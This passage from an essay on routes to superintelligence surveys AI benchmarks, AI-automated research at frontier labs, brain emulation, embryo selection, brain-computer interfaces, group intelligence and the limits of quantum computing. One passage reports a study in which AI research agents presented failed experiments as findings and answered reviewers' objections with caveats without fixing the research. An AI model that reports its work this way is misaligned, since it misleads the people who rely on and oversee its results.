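With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates a similar effect with an earlier model. Comparisons between models can also mislead when the harnesses differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

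ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But people keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably closer to how humans play. The 37-point gap comes from how the software handles memory, which makes it a small, real example of the single missing ingredient discussed above.

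With the adapter, Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games.

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes METR's result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not measure much beyond that without new tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. However, few employers would accept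 a 50% success rate from a person.

Results are weaker on less tidy work. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) on scientific research tasks, up from 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5. These are Anthropic's figures, with a standard error of about four points. OpenAI calls Astra state of the art in operating computers and browsers, but that compares it with other models, not with an experienced office worker.

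Machines have gone furthest past humans, from Deep Blue to FrontierMath, in abilities where a program can easily check the result, which lets developers train on millions of attempts. Part of this pattern may be an illusion, since superhuman performance is also easier to notice where somebody can score it. A model might already give better legal advice than most lawyers without anyone having a good way to show it.

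### Ten abilities and one score

Benchmark designers choose tasks for many different reasons, so a list of benchmarks doesn't show how close a system is to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human psychology instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It identifies the abilities this involves using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad and narrow abilities based on a century of test results.

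The definition covers ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%. Within each ability, a system earns points for narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each. A score of 100% means AGI. Physical skills such as movement and touch don't count. The definition specifies kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them.

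| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

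Seven of the ten abilities improved between the two models, and three did not change. The most serious gap is long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from recent experience and keep them, where both models score zero. Retrieval is a separate ability because a system can recall what it learned in training but be unable to add to it. Retrieval also includes not making things up.

There seems to be no standard rescoring for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. Astra would presumably score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, but its ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether it can learn something one week and use it the next, because the adapter helps it within a game, which requires memory over a much shorter period.

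The equal weights are open to criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritise breadth, but the theory gives no reason to treat speed as exactly as important as reasoning. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. Someone who thinks memory matters little could lower its weight and raise the score.

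Adding up the ability scores is a bigger problem than how they are weighted, because strength in one field then makes up for weakness in another. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it could not learn a job over several months. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure based on coherence instead. A simple way to penalise imbalance is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. That is too harsh to be useful for tracking progress, though it fits the requirement that an AGI reach the required level in every field.

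The total rose from 27% to 57% in two years, but we can't predict from that rise how long the memory gap will last, so the total is a poor guide to timing.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the leading language models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, even if imperfectly. Their standard is mainly breadth, so it is close to the "Emerging AGI" level defined by Morris and colleagues.

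Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 revived the claim in September 2026, but ARC Prize, the foundation that launched the test, does not make it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It still considers Astra a noticeable step change.

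Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to have every ability of a well-educated adult, and by that standard GPT-5 was only a little over halfway there. Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, but they also describe AGI as a goal that may come within reach in the next decade.

Most of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Both sides can accept that current models have more knowledge than any person and are poor at long-term learning. These models are already far above human level in some fields but still don't count as AGI under several definitions, which is what matters for the order of steps.

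The dispute also affects what would count as skipping a step. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that the AGI stage began years ago, so in their view superintelligence can no longer come before it. Someone who judges AGI by the ten abilities can still expect a system to go from having one serious gap to being far above human level in a single generation.

### How much AI research AI already does

The specialist route requires a machine that is good at AI research without being an AGI. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the most detailed set in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI to rate tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop.

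Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction. None was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and then developing, testing and deploying the solution without human involvement.

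These figures are self-reported. Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI claimed a similar milestone in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

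AI can do a large share of the work without greatly speeding it up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

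METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, and said that growth in computing power did not explain it.

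METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement in August could both be true because they use different baselines. METR compares the present with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared the present with an imagined present without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. This arithmetic is rough, and the earlier period already included some help from AI.

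METR's estimate is the best outside evidence so far, but few people can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

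Other indicators are weaker. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this means each researcher's output has more than doubled if code quality has not changed, but some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy and thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, according to Tom's Hardware. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. In informal polls in October, some employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR (2026) had warned in May that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

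### Good at engineering, poor at judgement

AI agents do best when a program can score the result. Tom's Hardware reports that on an internal Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold gain in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about a 52-fold gain by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. By that measure, AI is already superhuman at one part of AI research.

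In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing hardware and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. These graders had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up their findings because they were not online.

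The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their credits unspent.

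Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. The study dates from mid-2026, before Astra and the newer Claude models. Even so, it is better evidence about research judgement than Anthropic's own test. In that test, models chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked the 129 moments because the human's choice left room for improvement.

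Human attention now limits how much the agents' engineering skill can achieve. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed.

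These observations support the modest version of the specialist route, in which AI helps to develop its successors before AGI exists. Systems that fall short of AGI by most definitions are already speeding up that work. But the evidence is a poor test of the strong version, in which a narrow system does the research alone. Claude and GPT are broad systems that also write essays and answer medical questions, and it is unclear how much their skill at AI research depends on that breadth. They also still rely on people to choose problems and recognise dead ends, which a lone specialist would have to do itself.

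### Where the measurements stop

Over the past few years, AI systems have become both more general and stronger. GPT-5 was broader than GPT-4 and much better at mathematics, and Astra improved on unfamiliar games as well as on research problems. This doesn't prove that the two must go together, because developers have put most of their money into general models. Nobody knows how far the same investment would have taken a system specialized in AI research.

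No observed system is above human level in virtually every field, and current tests would be a poor way to identify one. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra credit for surpassing a well-educated adult, so a brilliant mathematician and a competent one can both get the full 10% for mathematics. A model that scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 can show almost no further improvement on it. METR can add longer tasks, but it needs skilled people to establish how long those tasks take humans.

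Chess engines kept improving for decades after Deep Blue, and the best are now far stronger than any human champion. But because of the Evaluation Problem, we can't infer from chess whether a general system would also keep improving past human level.

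## Feasibility studies: routes through brains and human groups

Human brains already have general intelligence, so a route that starts with brains doesn't require anyone to invent it. The main proposals are to copy a brain into a computer, select embryos for intelligence, connect brains to machines, or organise people better. They depend on very different technologies, and not all of them avoid AGI.

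### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a three-step roadmap for it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts.

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice. Most workshop participants thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough.
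2. Interpretation. Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates their properties.
3. Simulation. A computer updates the state of all these parts from moment to moment and connects the model to a simulated body and environment.

Emulating a brain would require knowing what its parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not how the brain produces intelligence. This works only if the brain has scale separation, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for a level of detail below which finer events stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a program can imitate an old computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. Turbulent water lacks one because small swirls keep affecting large ones.

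Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, and the computing power needed depends enormously on it. The years below are the roadmap's estimates of when $1 million would buy enough processing power. In each case, the earlier year is based on trends in supercomputers and the later one on trends in ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|
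| Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons' pulses and synapses | $10^{18}$ | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of many chemicals as well | $10^{25}$ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2111–2201 |

The third row divides the brain's neurons into $10^{15}$ compartments. Each needs about 1,000 operations per time step, and there are 10,000 steps per second, for a total of $10^{22}$ operations per second. In an informal poll, most participants expected an emulation to need the detail of the second, third or fourth row, whose computing requirements differ by up to a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the third row is detailed enough.

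### What neuroscientists have mapped

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers published the first one in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, was completed in 2024, and one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in 2025.

Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest, which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

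Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the human total to around $86 billion.

Much of the saving comes from AI. Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the map would cost roughly half a billion dollars.

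However, a wiring map doesn't show how neurons behave, because electron microscope images contain little information about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers also need to record living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, 50% of the neurons in the worm and 1% in mice, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual pulses. Researchers can store preserved tissue for years before imaging it, but they must record a brain while it is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer much of the brain's function from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

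Computers are a smaller obstacle than the 2008 roadmap suggested. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would take up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, which is within reach of the largest supercomputers. It would also need about 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, enough to fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the best graphics processors in their comparison. Human neurons probably need more, and the processors would have to exchange data very quickly, but AI companies already run larger clusters.

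Models based on the fly's connectome have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu, who led work on one such model, also co-wrote the 2025 report. These models are still not emulations, because an emulation has to produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or not.

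Sceptics point out that four decades after the worm's connectome was mapped, there is still no convincing digital worm. An article on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 website acknowledges this objection, and acknowledges that Blue Brain, an attempt to simulate a rodent brain that began in 2005, fell short of several of its goals. The State of Brain Emulation project answers that even the worm data are incomplete. That is plausible, but it also means that the method has not yet worked on the worm, its easiest test.

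*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* predicts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. It is partly an appeal to funders, so its optimism should be read with some caution. For humans, the Allen Institute, which employs one of the report's authors, estimates "likely a few decades" in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) runs many random scenarios for computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and finds a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all.

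### Whether an emulation would be an AGI

A faithful emulation of an ordinary adult could do the same cognitive work as that adult, so it would meet Genewein and colleagues' median-human standard for AGI. Even if its intelligence is considered copied rather than artificial, it would still be human-level software that people could run faster or duplicate. Developing emulation first therefore probably wouldn't bypass AGI, although the general intelligence wouldn't come from machine learning.

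Brain emulation might still skip the human-level stage if the first emulation ran a thousand times faster than a brain, which would make it a speed superintelligence immediately. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time, because they thought computing power would be one of the main limits. If data are the limit instead, computers will have more time to improve before anyone completes a scan, and the first emulation could be fast from the start. But emulation might also arrive late because the brain needs a very detailed model. In Sandberg's scenarios, later emulations were more likely to run into computing problems.

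Making an emulation think better is harder than making it think faster, as Chalmers pointed out. Following the roadmap requires little understanding of intelligence, so researchers could finish an emulation without knowing how to improve it. They could at least edit copies and undo their mistakes, which they can't do with a living person.

### Choosing among embryos

In fertility treatment, a clinic often has several embryos and implants one. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents could then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

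Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. Suppose additive genetic effects explain half of that variance, or 112.5. Siblings share parents, so only about half of this genetic variance, 56.25, is between siblings, giving a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

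In general, if a score explains a share $v$ of the variance in IQ, the expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = e_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{v}{2}}$$

where $e_n$ is the average height of the best of $n$ draws, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain only from 11.5 to 18.8 points, so a better score soon matters more than extra embryos.

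The 11.5 points assume a perfect score, and real scores are far less accurate. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) calculated that the scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, with wide uncertainty for any one child. The study also tested predictions of height, which scores capture better than IQ, in 28 families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*.

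Better scores would help, but it is unclear how much the scores can improve. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the limit at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, because common genetic variants explain about a third of the variance in intelligence. Some of that third may reflect the home that parents with certain genes provide, which would be the same for all their embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* therefore uses a heritability of only 0.14 within families. With that value, the formula gives at most about 6 IQ points.

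| What the score captures | Average gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|
| All additive genetic effects, explaining half the variance | 11.5 points |
| Common variants, explaining a third | 9 points |
| Effects within families, explaining 14% | 6 points |
| What scores could predict in 2019 | 2.5 points |

Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reports that Shai Carmi, one of Karavani's co-authors, thought bigger gains might be possible in about 20 years. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* mentions a company that already offers selection for predicted cognitive ability. Even a perfect score would not produce a superintelligence in one generation, since 11.5 points is less than the difference between many pairs of siblings.

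Shulman and Bostrom see more potential in iterated embryo selection. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Each round would take perhaps six months, so ten rounds would take about five years. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article, says that this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making working sperm and eggs from human embryonic stem cells.

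Researchers estimate the scores from people alive now, but after several rounds the embryos would carry combinations of variants that nobody has ever had, so the predicted gains might not keep adding up. Even a gain of three standard deviations would take an average family's child only to an IQ of 145, which is far short of superintelligence and which about one person in 740 already reaches.

Embryo selection avoids AGI, because an enhanced person is not artificial, but it is very slow. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2027 would begin a research career around 2050. Iterated selection would take even longer, because the laboratory rounds would come first.

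### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, and some also send signals back. The best measured communication rates come from paralysed people with implanted electrodes. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in 2021 that one participant wrote 90 characters a minute by attempting handwriting. In 2023 they reported 62 words a minute from attempted speech, with about one word in four wrong when the vocabulary was large. These interfaces restore a lost ability, but they are still slower than ordinary speech, which runs at roughly 150 words a minute.

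In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a faster connection between brain and computer would add little for healthy people because bandwidth does not limit thought. The eye already sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and the slow part is making sense of them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister support this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimating that people typing, playing games or solving puzzles process only about 10 bits a second.

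Supporters of brain-computer interfaces could answer that the aim is to add processing power as well as data, but Bostrom thinks people can get most of that benefit without surgery, by looking at a screen. Downloading knowledge directly into a brain is difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Connecting a brain to a computer avoids AGI if the computer contributes only narrow skills, but not if it contributes general reasoning, because the computer would then be an AGI itself.

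### Groups of people

Psychologists have tried to measure the advantages groups have over individuals. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups did better when members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions.

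Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three smaller studies, the members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no clear difference. Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found the factor again and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' skill does. There is fairly good evidence that some groups are generally better than others, but researchers still dispute the cause.

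In any case, the factor compares small groups with each other, so it can't show that a group is superintelligent. Large groups can do things no individual could, such as designing an airliner, but they are much less impressive at tasks that need one continuous line of thought. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

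Whether an organisation could count as superintelligent depends on what it is compared with. A large research institute already outperforms any single person in many fields. But Bostrom's collective superintelligence must far exceed every existing cognitive system, including existing organisations. Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI limits the human experts to 2010 technology, so a modern organisation with better tools might meet it in a few fields, such as protein structure, where AlphaFold does in minutes what once took months in a laboratory. That advantage comes from narrow AI, so an organisation with enough such tools could in principle become superintelligent without AGI, though none is close to meeting the standard in virtually all fields.

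Grabowska and Gunia are also sceptical. They consider cognitive enhancement slow and ineffective, and think a collective superintelligence would need computing on a scale that is probably unattainable. The second objection applies mainly to visions of tiny robots linking brains to a shared cloud. Ordinary organisations don't need computing on that scale, but the difficulty of coordinating people limits them.

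### Speeding up AI research instead

Even if these routes can't easily reach superintelligence themselves, they might still matter by producing better AI researchers. A small rise in average ability can greatly increase the number of people with very high ability. If embryo selection raised every child's expected IQ by 2.5 points, about 70% more people would exceed 145, and a rise of 11.5 points would multiply their number by more than nine. But not every child would come from a selected embryo, and if 2% did, the larger gain would add only about 17% to the group above 145, and the smaller one about 1%. These figures assume average parents and that everything else stays the same.

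Making people smarter could help or harm AI safety. *New Paper*, a note from the AI safety institute MIRI, suggests that smarter people might be more likely to build safe AI. They might also speed up AGI research more than safety work, because AGI research is easier to divide among many people.

Timing is the bigger problem for this view. Selected children would enter research in the 2050s, and human emulation is probably decades away. AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI research, so the new researchers might arrive after the work they were meant to speed up is done. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the related hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking during the transition to superintelligence, but this also depends on emulation being developed in time.

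AI is currently helping brain mapping rather than the reverse, by making it possible to trace neurons cheaply. A powerful AI might speed up emulation much more than emulation research is now speeding up AI. Partial results could still help AI before a full emulation exists, for example if a fly's circuits revealed an efficient way to learn. Of the routes in this section, only better organisation needs no new biology and could affect AI research now, though nobody has measured how much faster a better-organised laboratory would reach AGI.

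## Mathematical results: what quantum computers can and cannot compute

A quantum computer that could produce superintelligence by itself would be the clearest case of a skipped step, because it would need neither a brain nor an AGI to start from. Grabowska and Gunia cite several writers who expect quantum computers at least to help. In 2013, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the singularity would involve various technologies, including quantum computing. Yampolskiy (2018), Miller (2019), and Baaquie and Kwek (2023) expected quantum computers to accelerate the singularity.

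The case for quantum computing usually rests on growth in computing power, which quantum computers might sustain after ordinary chips reach their limits. Bolder versions add that quantum computers could solve problems no ordinary computer can solve at all, or that minds depend on quantum effects and therefore need a quantum machine. Theorems bear directly on the claims about computing because they limit what any quantum computer can do, however well engineers build it.

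### What a classical computer can imitate

A classical computer can simulate a quantum one by storing all the amplitudes and updating them after each operation. The number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes and 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes. With 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. But a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited time and memory, so it can always finish the simulation. A quantum computer therefore can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't.

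The best-known question of that kind is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which is called the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it in every case. If some program H could, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist. Answering such questions would be hypercomputation, which quantum computers can't do.

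Each extra qubit doubles the list of numbers needed to describe a quantum computer's state classically. This is often mistaken for a doubling of the computer's power, but whether a program runs any faster depends on whether its wrong answers cancel.

A classical computer can also do the calculation without storing the list. It can follow one path through the quantum computation at a time, multiply the numbers along it, add the product to a running total and discard the path. This takes very little memory but an enormous amount of time. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani used this kind of argument to place quantum computing among the standard classes of yes-or-no problems. In the table, "efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

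| Class | Problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A classical computer can solve them efficiently | Is this number prime? |
| NP | A classical computer can efficiently check a proposed solution when the answer is yes | Is there a round trip through these towns shorter than 1,000 km? |
| BQP | A quantum computer can solve them efficiently, with a small chance of error | Does this number have a factor below 1,000,000? |
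| PSPACE | A classical computer can solve them with modest memory and any amount of time | Can the first player force a win from this position in Hex? |

P lies inside both NP and BQP, and all three lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can efficiently solve any yes-or-no problem that classical computers can't. Because of these inclusions, such a proof would also show that P and PSPACE differ, which is itself a famous open question.

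The hardest problems in NP, such as the round-trip problem, are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all of NP. Most researchers believe that BQP doesn't contain these problems. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, note that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for them, quantum or classical. BQP and NP both contain all of P and the factoring problem in the table, so Grabowska and Gunia go too far when they write that the two classes do not overlap.

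### Searching without clues

Suppose one item in a list of a million is correct, and the only way to recognise it is to check it. A classical computer needs about 500,000 checks on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about 785, which is $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ for a list of $N$ items.

1. The algorithm starts with every item at the same amplitude, 0.001, so that each has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up if someone measures.
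2. A check, applied to the whole superposition, flips the sign of the right item's amplitude to −0.001.
3. A further operation reflects every amplitude about the average. The average is still almost exactly 0.001, so the right item moves from −0.001 to about 0.003 and the others hardly move.
4. The algorithm repeats the check and the reflection. Each round adds about 0.002 to the right item at first, and less towards the end.

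The chance of success is the square of the amplitude, so it grows slowly at first and then quickly.

| Checks | Chance of success, classical | Chance of success, Grover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 400 | 0.04% | 52% |
| 785 | 0.08% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,570 | 0.16% | Nearly 0% |

In the last row, the algorithm has run too long, and the extra rounds have brought the right answer's amplitude back down. If a quantum computer really tried all million answers at once, it would need only one check.

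No quantum algorithm for unstructured search can be much faster than Grover's. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved this before Grover's paper appeared in a journal. An algorithm that makes $T$ checks has to spread them over $N$ items, so some item receives the equivalent of at most $T/N$ checks. If that item became the right one, the final state would change by at most a small multiple of $T/\sqrt{N}$. A measurement could hardly detect the change until $T$ was about as large as $\sqrt{N}$.

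A quadratic speed-up halves the exponent in the number of checks. A puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{30}$ combinations, and Grover's algorithm needs about $10^{15}$ checks to solve it. With 200 choices, it needs about $10^{30}$. The same growth limits a quantum computer that tries every possible program to find a superintelligent one. Even if such a program were only 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than this paragraph, the search would take about $2^{500}$ checks.

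Another limit is that nobody can extract more than one bit from one qubit, as Alexander Holevo proved in 1973, even though a qubit's amplitudes can have infinitely many digits and so could in theory hold unlimited information. Grabowska and Gunia use this as a reason to doubt that quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. It seems a weak reason to me, because the solution to a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices is only 100 bits long, so 100 qubits could carry it. The proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal is a better reason, though it covers only searches that can't use a problem's structure to narrow the options.

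### Where the large gains come from

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm uses a pattern in the problem it solves. It finds the factors of a large number by finding the period of a repeating sequence.

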